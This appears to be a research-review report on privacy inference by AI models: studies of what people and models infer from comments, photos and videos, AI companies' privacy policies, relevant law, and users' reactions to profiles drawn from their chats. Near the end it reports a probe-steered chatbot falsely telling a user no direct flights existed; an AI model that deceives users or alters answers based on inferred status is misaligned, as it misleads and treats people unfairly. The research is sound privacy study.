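Two edits to a comment about business school show what separated good rewrites from bad ones. The original read "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" One participant changed "MBA" to "Getting my degree", and the model could no longer infer the qualification. Another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA", which didn't prevent the inference. But the successful version still reveals that the writer has a degree. A rewrite could count as effective if it hid the exact answer and left a vaguer one, so even the 28% figure may overstate how much people concealed.

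The comment about Munich named the Residenz, the city's former royal palace, and said that the ghost of an executed monarch wandered its ornate halls. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" and left the rest, and the model still inferred the city, because few famous palaces have a story like this one. One participant did better by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate".

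In other cases ChatGPT did better. For the taxi driver's comment, one participant replaced "driving them around" with a phrase about giving people rides, which gives the same clue. ChatGPT removed the mention of driving and wrote that people respected the writer more "when interacting with them".

Hiding a clue can also make a message less useful. The researchers measured how close each rewrite was to the original with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning on which 1 means nearly identical. Successful rewrites scored lower than failed ones, but almost all scores were above 0.9 and none were below 0.8. The researchers conclude that people can often remove the privacy risk without changing the meaning much. Some of the rewrites cast doubt on this. One participant turned a comment about acting into a jumble that includes "lesser club women drama!", which must also have scored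 at least 0.8. Another reduced a complaint about busy spots downtown to "People on social media know a lot of places." That blocked the inference about age but lost most of the point. A person asking an assistant for help would often lose more, since the assistant may need the details that identify them, such as the city when they are planning an evening tour of the Residenz in Munich.

Automated rewriting can probably do better than ChatGPT's 50%, because ChatGPT made only one attempt at each comment and nobody checked the result before the final test. *GRASP* (2026) builds on a method that alternates between two models, one that infers the attributes a text still reveals and one that edits the text to remove them. In the Munich example, the first model would have shown that "a famous palace" still revealed the city, and the second could have tried again.

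### Which kinds of rewriting worked

To see how people approached the task, the researchers read 124 rewrites and labelled each with one or more of five strategies.

| Strategy | Share of the sample that used it | How often these rewrites blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
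| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

These success rates are far higher than the overall 28% because the researchers picked two successful and two failed rewrites of each comment wherever they could, so successes made up about half the sample. The table can show which strategies did better than others, but not how often any of them would work in general use. Scaling the counts back to an overall success rate of 28% would put paraphrasing at about 18% and leaving something out at about 40%. These figures are also rough, because the sample gave every comment the same weight however hard it was to disguise.

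Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least successful. It often changes only the words around the clue. For example, the comment "Even eating out feels like luxury now" became a statement that eating out is a very rare treat, and the model still inferred a middle income. Paraphrasing worked when it happened to change the clue itself. One participant replaced "shakshuka" with a description of a tomato and egg dish, and the model could no longer infer that the writer was born in Jerusalem. That edit could equally count as making a detail more general, so the categories overlap somewhat.

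The order of the other four strategies means little. Only 14 rewrites in the sample added ambiguity and only 12 added false or irrelevant information, so the ranking would have changed if a couple of rewrites had turned out differently.

Advising people to cut or generalise instead of paraphrasing might also not help them much. Two participants shortened the comment "Port city's nice; homegrown shop life suits me better", which revealed that the writer owned a shop. One removed "homegrown shop" and succeeded in hiding this, while the other removed only "homegrown" and failed. They used the same strategy, but only the first had found the clue. Participants who chose the more successful strategies may have done so because they already knew what to hide, in which case pointing out the clue would be more useful than recommending a strategy.

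### How far the results apply to real conversations

The comments were synthetic, but this may matter less than it seems. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), which introduced SynthPAI, describes a test in which people tried to tell the dataset's comments from real ones. They found the two about equally realistic, and many were right less than half the time. However, these were online comments, and people write differently to an assistant. They ask for things, paste in documents and explain their circumstances at length.

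Users of AI assistants also write much more than the one or two sentences that participants in *Beyond PII* judged at a time, and an assistant may have months of conversation to draw on. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested could often make inferences from even a small part of such a history. Predicting what a whole history reveals must be harder than predicting what one comment reveals. Preventing the inference is also harder, because a user who disguises one message may have revealed the same thing in another.

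The survey also made prediction easier by asking participants to do it. The instructions told them to choose "very unlikely" for every attribute if they thought a comment revealed nothing. But they had already worked through a practice question about inference, and after every comment they learned that a model could infer something from it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably encouraged people to look for patterns and choose too many attributes. Someone writing a quick email with an assistant's help isn't asked to look for inferences, and would probably notice fewer than the 48% that participants spotted. They also wouldn't know which attribute to hide, so they would probably succeed at blocking inferences less than 28% of the time.

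However, the participants were paid a flat $6 to disguise strangers, and someone with a health condition or an unsympathetic employer might try much harder to disguise themselves. More effort would not necessarily help if they had misidentified the clue that gave them away.

### Evidence from photos and videos

Assistants can also read images, and people seem to have a similar sense of what images and text reveal. In *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in China described what they thought AI could infer from videos that users post on social media. Fourteen mentioned location and 13 mentioned basic demographics such as age or gender, but only seven mentioned income and five occupation. As with text, location ranked at the top and occupation near the bottom. This may partly reflect experience, as several participants had seen a model identify a place, including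 one who said they were "dumbfounded" when a model named the street from a photo of a pigeon. The interviews recorded what people thought of and did not test whether they were right.

For text, a careful stranger's guesses are a decent guide to what a model can infer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, offer some evidence on how far this holds for videos. They collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people, then asked 60 participants, whose average age was 23, to watch ten videos each and guess seven attributes of each video's maker. Six participants judged each video, so the guesses cover only about 100 of the 508. Participants guessed gender correctly 67% of the time and age 56% of the time, but location only 31%, occupation 30% and income 23%.

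The researchers describe the models' performance as "superhuman". The best model was right about occupation 77% of the time when it answered, but it answered for only 3.5% of the videos and said "unknown" for the rest. The human participants always gave an occupation, so their accuracy and the model's were measured on very different sets of videos. Alibaba's qwen-vl-max is a fairer comparison because it answered about three quarters of the time for most attributes. It was better than people at identifying gender, location and occupation, but worse at age, education and income. This evidence suggests that what a stranger could guess from a video is still a reasonable first estimate of what the models of that time could infer, at least for common attributes.

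Newer models have made this rule less safe for location. *VeilLens* (2026) tested several models on 500 street photos from 18 European cities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 74% of them within 10 kilometres of the right spot and 40% within 500 metres. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 46% and 16%. Someone who judged the risk by the older model would have badly underestimated the newer one. The street photos may have been unusually easy, though. Another recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 42% of them within 500 metres, but only 15% of the photos in a more varied collection.

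The same experiment included an equivalent of removing names from a text. When the researchers blurred the writing on signs and shopfronts, the share of images that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within 10 kilometres fell only from 74% to 70%. As with the Munich ghost, the rest of the scene usually contained enough to identify the place. The researchers' own tool, which finds and paints over the features that reveal a location, reduced the share to 36%.

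Twenty-five people looked at eight examples of what the *VeilLens* system had inferred from photos and changed in them, six of them about location. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their prior awareness that AI can infer private information from photos at 4.6 on average, and their surprise at how much the photos revealed at 4.8. People can evidently know that inference is possible and still be surprised by how much can be inferred. But the photos were not their own, and nobody asked them to guess the location, or what a model would infer about it, before they saw the answer.

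### Evidence from people's own data

Several studies have used participants' own data, but most showed them the inferences and then asked for their reactions. Monteiro and colleagues did this with ChatGPT histories, and *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) did it with phone data. Surprise at an inference suggests that a person had not expected it, but it is a poor substitute for a prediction because people who have just seen an answer easily come to feel they knew it all along.

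*Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 19 people spent two weeks using an app that showed them what a language model could tell about location from photos they intended to share. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were more aware of the risk. The interviews do not establish whether they had become better at predicting which photos would reveal a location.

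*The Neighborhood*, by Yu, Símon and Wilson, comes closest to testing everyday caution. More than 250 people posted, commented and liked posts on a simulated social network. Afterwards, the researchers told them that a language model could profile them from this activity and asked permission to do it. Participants generally judged their profiles to be accurate, even though many had described themselves as protective of their data, and the profiles were more accurate for people who had been more active on the site. This suggests that thinking of oneself as careful offers little protection. However, because participants did not know they would be profiled, the study does not show that people fail when they try to hide something.

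Nobody seems to have asked people to predict what an assistant could infer from their own messages and then compared the predictions with its actual inferences. It is hard to guess how well people would do from the results for strangers' comments. Some clues should be easier to spot because people know the truth about themselves. A taxi driver rereading a remark about driving people around would almost certainly notice the connection that most survey participants missed. But people could also overlook clues in their own dialect, job and habits because these seem ordinary to them. Alice might well notice that "again" hints at a continuing illness but never think about what her apologetic tone suggests about her job.

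## What privacy notices say about inference and how much reaches users

People who cannot work out what an assistant might infer about them could learn it from the company that runs the assistant. Companies mostly explain such things in privacy notices, meaning any text or display about how they use people's data, from a full policy to a one-line prompt. A notice can inform someone's choice only if it mentions the inferences that matter to that person, and if they see, read and understand it before choosing.

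Losses at these five steps multiply. The table below is an illustration with made-up numbers, and follows 1,000 new users of an assistant.

| Step | Share who get past it (made up) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 80% | 800 |
| Read it | 20% | 160 |
| Understand it | 50% | 80 |
| Find in it the inferences that matter to them | 25% | 20 |
| Get it before they choose | 50% | 10 |

Half the people who read this imaginary notice understand it, but only 1% of users end up informed. If the company got all 1,000 people to see, read and understand the notice but left its content and timing alone, only 125 would be informed. If it fixed the content and timing but no more people saw, read and understood the notice, only 80 would be. Real figures are harder to combine because each share has to describe the people who got past the earlier steps. For example, someone who reads a policy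 to the end probably understands more of it than the average user would.

### How many people read privacy policies

In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated how long it took to read websites' privacy policies. According to Out-Law News' *Average privacy policy takes 10 minutes to read, research finds*, the policies they looked at included one of 144 words and one of 7,669, and some would have taken over half an hour to read. Reading the policy of every site a person visited would have taken hundreds of hours a year.

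Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later observed what 543 students did when asked to join a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service included clauses about passing data to employers and handing over a first-born child as payment, which 98% of the students missed.

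In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they often, almost always or always click "agree" without reading a privacy policy. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), asked 267 US chatbot users whether they review chatbots' policies or terms. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 2.38. The average was 2.30 when they were asked whether they felt well informed about a chatbot's data practices before starting to use it. The researchers call this slightly below neutral, but that seems to understate the gap, since the midpoint is 3.

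These averages don't show what share of users read anything, and people may exaggerate how much they read. The researchers also recruited participants through social media and friends, and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, so other users may well read less. People who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed than others. They may have felt this way because they were more familiar with the product, since *Beyond PII* found no sign that frequent users are better at predicting inferences. In Gumusel and colleagues' study, 41% of participants said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat. But only 7% of people in Malki and colleagues' British survey had opted out of model training, so few people may act on such intentions.

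Policy updates probably reach fewer users than the original policy. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) calls it likely that users don't read updates, since people tend not to read the terms in the first place, but it doesn't measure this. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not when they issue or change supplementary documents.

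### How hard the policies are to understand

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of nine AI companies' privacy policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The average version had 3,346 words, which would take about 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. It was 54% longer than the average policy for websites and apps in 2019. But the paper also cites an average of 3,200 words for popular software in 2018, so AI companies' policies are about as long as one would expect from large companies.

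The number of documents has made privacy notices harder to read. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to establish how six American developers use people's chats. For OpenAI, they read the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of frequently asked questions. Nearly every developer described some practices only in a supplementary document. The researchers found it challenging to check their questions across so many documents and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers.

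Tao and colleagues scored the policies with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The median reading grade level of AI policies rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, roughly the last years of an undergraduate degree. The median for ordinary software policies was 13.2 in 2019. About three quarters of the sentences in the AI policies contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023. The researchers conclude that AI policies are vaguer than others, but the difference is small, since their comparison figure from 2021 is 72%.

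The formula doesn't measure how hard a sentence is to interpret. For example, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) contains the sentence "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." It has 13 words and 25 syllables, which gives a grade of about 12, well below the median. Most adults could easily read it aloud, but far fewer could explain what it rules out.

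### What OpenAI writes about inference

That sentence is the only one in the 10 September 2026 version of the US policy that uses the word "inferring". It comes near the end, under a heading for disclosures that some state laws require. OpenAI's promise covers only conclusions drawn from sensitive data. It does not rule out sensitive conclusions drawn from ordinary data, such as a guess about someone's religion from the dates they take off work. A reader might miss this limit and think that ChatGPT does not guess at people's health or religion.

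The words "for the purpose of" narrow the promise further. If an assistant works out that Alice is ill in order to word her email better, OpenAI could argue that the purpose was to write an email. This may be how the promise can be consistent with the health information that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory, although some users had stated such information outright.

OpenAI does not explain in its policies which data it considers sensitive, as WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* pointed out. Users may understand the word broadly. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above email and social media posts. If OpenAI used the word this broadly, its promise about sensitive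 data would rule out inferring anything from chats, and much of its personalisation would have to stop.

Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI describes inferences without calling them that. It may estimate a user's age, it works out a device's general area from its IP address, and it collects information about the "ads history and interests" of people on its Free and Go plans. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation writes more directly in its own *Privacy Policy*, which does not cover ChatGPT, that it may "draw inferences about you". The foundation's table for state laws lists inferences as a category of data and gives the example of a city of residence derived from an IP address. The equivalent table in OpenAI's policy has no such category and puts location from an IP address under "geolocation data".

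OpenAI tells European users more than American users about how it personalises advertising. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), it writes that where personalised advertising is available and switched on, "we use past chats to make the ads you see more relevant". It asks Free and Go users for consent first. Those who decline can choose generic ads, which may still draw on the current chat, or a free version with no ads and tighter usage limits. In the US policy, OpenAI writes only that it personalises ads for Free and Go users, subject to their settings. Neither policy explains what OpenAI infers about a person from their chats in order to choose ads.

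The US policy treats memory similarly. In the May 2026 version, OpenAI told users they could decide "whether we will remember details between chats". "Details" suggests facts the user supplied, although ChatGPT's memory has also held inferences. The policy uses the phrase "data from connected services" for email, calendars and anything else a person links to ChatGPT.

### What other developers write

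King and colleagues read the documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded the texts by hand because they did not trust a language model to do it reliably. The table briefly quotes five of the developers on how they use people's data.

| Developer | What it told users in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may use personal data "in an aggregated or de-identified form" to study user behaviour and train models |
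| Google | They should not enter "any data you would not want a reviewer to see" |
| Meta | It uses "information shared on Meta products", including posts and photos but not private messages |
| Microsoft | Its assistant, Copilot, recalls "key details you share, such as your name, interests, and goals" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT "can recall details and preferences you've shared" |

These passages are about what goes into the system. When Microsoft and OpenAI describe memory, they refer to things the user has shared, so a reader would picture a store of observations without inferences. But King and colleagues were mainly interested in training, and the companies may have written more about inference in parts the researchers did not quote. Several of the policies changed during the study, and some of this wording has probably changed since.

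The comparison also shows how much readers have to piece together. Four of the six developers offered personalisation that lasts beyond a single chat, but only Microsoft's privacy policy linked to details of how it worked. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, though for Amazon the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chat window because its privacy policies did not mention this. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive data from chats before training. King and colleagues note that this does not solve the privacy problem, because inference remains possible.

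Tao and colleagues report that several AI companies "assert they do not infer user characteristics", but the sentences they quote are weaker. xAI, for example, wrote that it does not process sensitive data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics", which is almost the same promise as OpenAI's and has the same gaps. Two researchers read these sentences carefully and still overstated the promise, which suggests ordinary readers could easily make the same mistake. Tao and colleagues also found that OpenAI once wrote that it might analyse the "general behavior and characteristics" of its users and later removed the clause, though the removal does not show whether the practice stopped.

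A separate study compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It found "structural opacity" and no general pattern of abuse, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Privacy law accounts for some of this wording. In a help article about its marketing, OpenAI writes that "Privacy laws dictate how we describe these activities in our privacy policy", and offers a plainer version. Privacy law also seems to explain the sentence about inferring characteristics. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people a right to limit how a business uses their sensitive information, which includes health, religion and the contents of emails. The right does not apply where a business handles this information without the purpose of inferring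 characteristics about the person. OpenAI uses nearly the same words, apparently to explain why it need not offer that right. Alice would have little reason to recognise the phrase, though a regulator would.

The CCPA also treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone. In March 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a legal opinion that a business must disclose inferences it generated internally to people who ask for their data, even if it drew them from public records or other information that it would not have to disclose. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method it used. The opinion carries weight with courts but does not bind them.

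Only people who ask get specific answers under this right. A business's public policy must list the categories of personal information it collected over the previous year, their sources, the purposes for collecting them and the third parties who received them. The OpenAI Foundation's one-line entry on inferences shows how little detail a business may give. Whether OpenAI should have a similar entry for ChatGPT depends on whether its memory and advertising systems create a "profile" as the Act uses the term, which the policy does not address. King and colleagues think the CCPA may cover inferences about specific people, but expect it to be a poor fit when the privacy problem comes from combining many chats.

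In Europe, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives it and how long it keeps it. Article 13 covers data the company collects from the person, while Article 14 covers data from elsewhere and also requires the company to name the categories of data. Neither article mentions conclusions the company draws itself, so it is unclear which one applies to them. A company must also explain the logic of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This duty would not normally cover an assistant that changes its tone because it has inferred that someone is ill.

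Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes this to include inferred data such as a credit score. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's. A stored note that Alice may have a chronic illness seems closer to the examiner's comments, since it is an assessment of one person.

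Scholars disagree about how much protection this gives people. Zaman and Garimella repeat an argument by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt that laws like the GDPR give people rights over the data they supply but "virtually no protection" against inferred data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more hopeful. In its example, a woman gives her name and address to get a loan, and an AI agent infers from these that she is a woman in a small town. The book argues that this inference is personal data under both the GDPR and India's data protection law. It also argues that, under the Indian law, inferring a protected attribute without being asked is unlawful because nobody told the customer about that purpose. India's Data Protection Board has not yet ruled on this argument.

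The pessimistic view seems too strong about access to stored inferences, given the European regulators' position. It is more accurate about whether people can find out about an inference, or object to it, before a company draws it. The right of access covers only what a company holds. The copies that Dash and colleagues studied contained the notes ChatGPT had written, but none of the further conclusions it could have drawn. If Alice asked for her data, she might receive a note about her health, but not the guess an assistant could make tomorrow from the same chats.

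### What a full reading would leave out

Suppose Alice, unusually, reads all of OpenAI's policy before writing her sick-leave email. She learns that the company stores her prompts, uses them to personalise her experience and may train its models on them unless she opts out. The policy doesn't suggest what the wording of one email could reveal about her job or health, so persuading more people to read it wouldn't teach them this. Rewriting it to cover such inferences would help Alice, but not the majority of users, who never open it.

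Companies have a good reason not to list every possible inference, because what an assistant can infer depends on what a person writes, what else the assistant can read and how good the model is, and all of these change. But a company could name the main kinds of inference, such as health, income and relationships, and give an example of each. An example can be short enough to fit in parentheses, as the OpenAI Foundation's did.

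Adding examples makes a long document longer. Tao and colleagues noticed that companies sometimes reduce vagueness by adding technical terms and descriptions, which makes the text harder to read. King and colleagues ask developers for clearer information on how they process data, but warn that "lengthier and more detailed disclosures" are not a solution. A full policy may be the wrong place for information about inference, and researchers have begun to test shorter and better-timed notices.

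Privacy policies usually reach people too early, when they are opening an account and have not yet written anything an assistant could draw inferences from. The system may also change afterwards. Someone who joined ChatGPT in early 2024 could not have read at the time about the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which can draw on their old chats.

Some notices tell users about a data-sharing choice the company has already made for them. In an email dated 30 April 2026, OpenAI told users that it now shared limited data, such as email addresses and cookie identifiers, with advertising partners to promote its own products on other sites. WIRED found the setting already switched on for two free accounts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. OpenAI said it was not sharing the content of chats. Free users had to find the setting in a menu to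 turn it off.

### What notices do for regulators, journalists and researchers

Regulators and researchers also use privacy policies. The US Federal Trade Commission can require companies to publish their data practices and follow what they publish. Because the country has no general federal privacy law, King and colleagues consider policies a vital record of what companies collect, though they think policies are a poor way to inform consumers. Their own study could not have been done without that record.

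Italy's data protection authority has also enforced the duty to inform people in a case against OpenAI. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI then added clearer disclosures and more controls over the use of data for training. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had not told people enough about how it processed their data. OpenAI contested the decision. The dispute was mainly about training data, so it is limited evidence that regulators will force companies to be clearer about inference.

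Outsiders, such as researchers or a rival's lawyers, can check old versions of a policy to see when a company has weakened a commitment. Tao and colleagues found 3,463 changes to individual sentences across their 74 versions. Mistral, for example, had written that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, and later replaced this with "good practices", a change few customers would have noticed.

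Similarly, a WIRED reporter noticed on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI's newly updated policy no longer included its assurance about inference from sensitive data. OpenAI said it had removed the sentence by mistake, and it added a similar one. Users, including those who had never read the policy, got the assurance back because a journalist had noticed the change. Services that monitor policies can also misreport such changes. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which an automated tracking service produces, logged a change on 2 May and for months described it as a clarification that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics. Anyone who relied on that summary would have thought the protection was new.

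A published promise is less useful to outsiders when it is vague, and they cannot tell from the text alone whether the company keeps it. Dash and colleagues needed records donated by users to compare OpenAI's policy on storing sensitive information with ChatGPT's behaviour.

Companies can also use their policies in their own defence. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". According to the company, these documents expressly tell users that it may disclose information about their ChatGPT use, including their prompts, to third parties. That argument does not depend on whether the user had read the documents.

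## How people react to a profile drawn from their chatbot history

In several studies, researchers showed people the conclusions a model drew from their own chatbot conversations, rather than describing such inferences in a policy. Most participants were interested, although many also found something that bothered them.

### Reactions to advertising profiles

This kind of research began with advertising. For more than a decade, researchers have shown people the interests Google or Facebook had assigned them, or what tracking companies could learn from their web browsing. Monteiro and colleagues summarise that people were often surprised, and found the profiles useful but also creepy or invasive.

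*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a Pew Research Center report (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019), has the best figures on how common such reactions are. In September 2018, a nationally representative sample of 963 American Facebook users logged in and opened the page where Facebook listed their interests and traits for advertisers. Of these users, 74% had not known the list existed, 59% called it at least somewhat accurate, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. Excluding people whose page was empty, 58% were uncomfortable.

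In the survey, 78% of people who thought their profile was inaccurate were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate.

People can misjudge whether an inference about them is accurate. In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, participants could check a platform's inferences only against what they remembered doing there. Someone who has forgotten a week of searches may reject a correct inference based on those searches.

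### How Monteiro and colleagues built the profiles

To try this method with chatbots, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54. Each person uploaded their exported ChatGPT history to a research tool called the Reflective Layer, which showed them what a language model could infer from it.

The tool read up to 100 recent conversations and at most four of the user's messages from each, taken from the beginning and end, where people usually explain what they want and how things turned out. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted observations from these messages, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1, proposed inferences in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. For example, it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from the observation that someone works as a software engineer at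 Google. The tool also merged duplicates and adjusted its confidence when it found supporting or conflicting evidence. Participants could trace any inference back to the observations and messages behind it.

GPT-5.1 also gave each inference a sensitivity score. Drawing on contextual integrity, the researchers instructed it to consider the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm disclosure could do. In their example of Alice, it gave a score of 84% to the inference that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

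The tool extracted 9,973 observations from 3,746 messages and generated 7,395 inferences, an average of 411 per person, or about two per message. ChatGPT had saved far less about the people whose data Dash and colleagues studied, an average of about 32 memories for each of the 65 who had any. The Reflective Layer therefore showed what a system could infer, which may be very different from what ChatGPT had stored.

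Each participant rated 12 inferences, except one who had only a single inference about relationships and rated 11, for a total of 215. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the remaining one with the highest sensitivity score. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how accurate, meaningful, useful, intrusive and surprising each inference was, and how comfortable they were with "the system" having made it. Because the tool selected half of the inferences for their sensitivity, comfort was probably lower than it would have been for 12 chosen at random.

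### Which inferences made people uncomfortable

Participants rated their comfort at 3.97 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they rated their feelings afterwards on the same range, interest averaged 4.33, while "upset" and "afraid" both averaged about 1.7. One participant said the tool was "almost like a journal" and had revealed patterns they hadn't noticed when looking through the old chats.

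Yet 14 of the 18 participants gave a comfort rating of 1 or 2 to at least one inference. This is what one would expect when people rate a dozen inferences each. At least 37 of the 215 inferences (17%) received such a rating, and if these had fallen at random, the share of participants with at least one would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹² ≈ 0.89

The actual share was 78%. By the same arithmetic, people could be comfortable with nearly every inference and still object to something in the full profile. If one inference in 100 bothered people, and those inferences were again distributed at random, about 98% of people with 411 inferences would have at least one that bothered them.

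Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. The table leaves out 98 inferences with ratings in between.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

High intrusiveness ratings were bound to go with low comfort to some extent, because the intrusiveness question asked whether the inference felt like "a violation of my personal boundaries". The effect of surprise is more informative. In a statistical model that included both intrusiveness and surprise, each one-unit increase in surprise reduced the odds of a higher comfort rating by about 76%. The table's middle row covers only 12 inferences, so its average is uncertain.

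One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she saw an inference that she might be socially isolated. She had not expected a system to work this out from her chats, though she did not dispute it or regret anything she had written. Fifteen of the 18 participants were concerned about how a system could have known something about them. If people generally spot only about half of the possible inferences, as respondents did in the *Beyond PII* survey, they are likely to be surprised often.

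Participants rated 166 of the inferences accurate but judged 23 of these not worth the system having. Twelve people said an accurate inference went too far because it came from a part of life they didn't use ChatGPT for. One of them used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to store anything about family or emotions. Nine could not see how the information would be useful, and five thought the subject was too sensitive.

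Inaccurate inferences were much more likely than accurate ones to cause discomfort. Of about 34 inferences that participants rated as inaccurate, 22 made them uncomfortable (65%), compared with 15 of the 166 accurate ones (9%). Hitlin and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern among Facebook users. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that the participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. The accurate inferences that caused discomfort tended to carry a clearer risk. One came from a chat about legal records and concerned gender identity, and others would have revealed a researcher's unpublished work.

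### Who participants would let use the inferences

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with three uses of each inference. The table shows the average ratings for all inferences and for the categories where people were most and least willing to share.

| Inferences | AI platform, to improve later chats | Advertisers, to show relevant ads | Third-party tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
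| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants with the highest general concern about privacy gave use by the platform an average rating of 3.56. Many saw this use as part of a bargain they had chosen, but did not see use by advertisers and other companies that way. One participant, who valued help with writing emails more than the boundary it crossed, said they had "consented and signed away that violation". People were more comfortable with the platform using an inference if they thought it was useful for the system to know, but this made no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it.

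Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so Monteiro and colleagues cannot tell which of the two mattered more. This matters in practice because OpenAI both runs a platform and sells ads, which it can base on some users' past chats. The researchers did not ask participants about a platform using inferences for its own advertising business, and the average of 3.75 applies only to a platform using them to improve conversations.

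The result for third-party tools is weaker. About half the participants did not distinguish these tools from advertisers, and one asked during the survey what the term meant. Those who saw a difference wanted to approve each action before a tool took it.

People also cared about why they had shared something. One participant had asked ChatGPT for ideas for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Others had shared an account with someone else, whose messages then shaped their profile. These participants did not think text entered for a particular task should count as a description of them. Participants generally wanted to correct wrong inferences and limit who could use accurate ones. In a sketching exercise, one participant drew three zones: personal life, which nobody should have access to; everyday tasks, which the platform could see but not use for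 personalisation; and professional life, which it could both see and use for personalisation.

### Watching a chatbot's estimate of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed people estimates that a chatbot's model formed during a conversation. The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a freely available model from Meta, because they could inspect its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these numbers:

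P(attribute) = σ(x · θ)

Here x is a list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ is a function that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probes were trained on conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. For each attribute, the probes were right at least 94% of the time on synthetic conversations that were not in the training data.

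The researchers also used probes to change the model's activations, which changed its answers. When they moved the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and wrote that none existed. Their dashboard therefore showed inferences that could affect the answers a user received. By contrast, most of the inferences in the Reflective Layer may never have influenced an answer from ChatGPT.

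Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used it without the dashboard, with the dashboard, and with a dashboard that let them change its estimates. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

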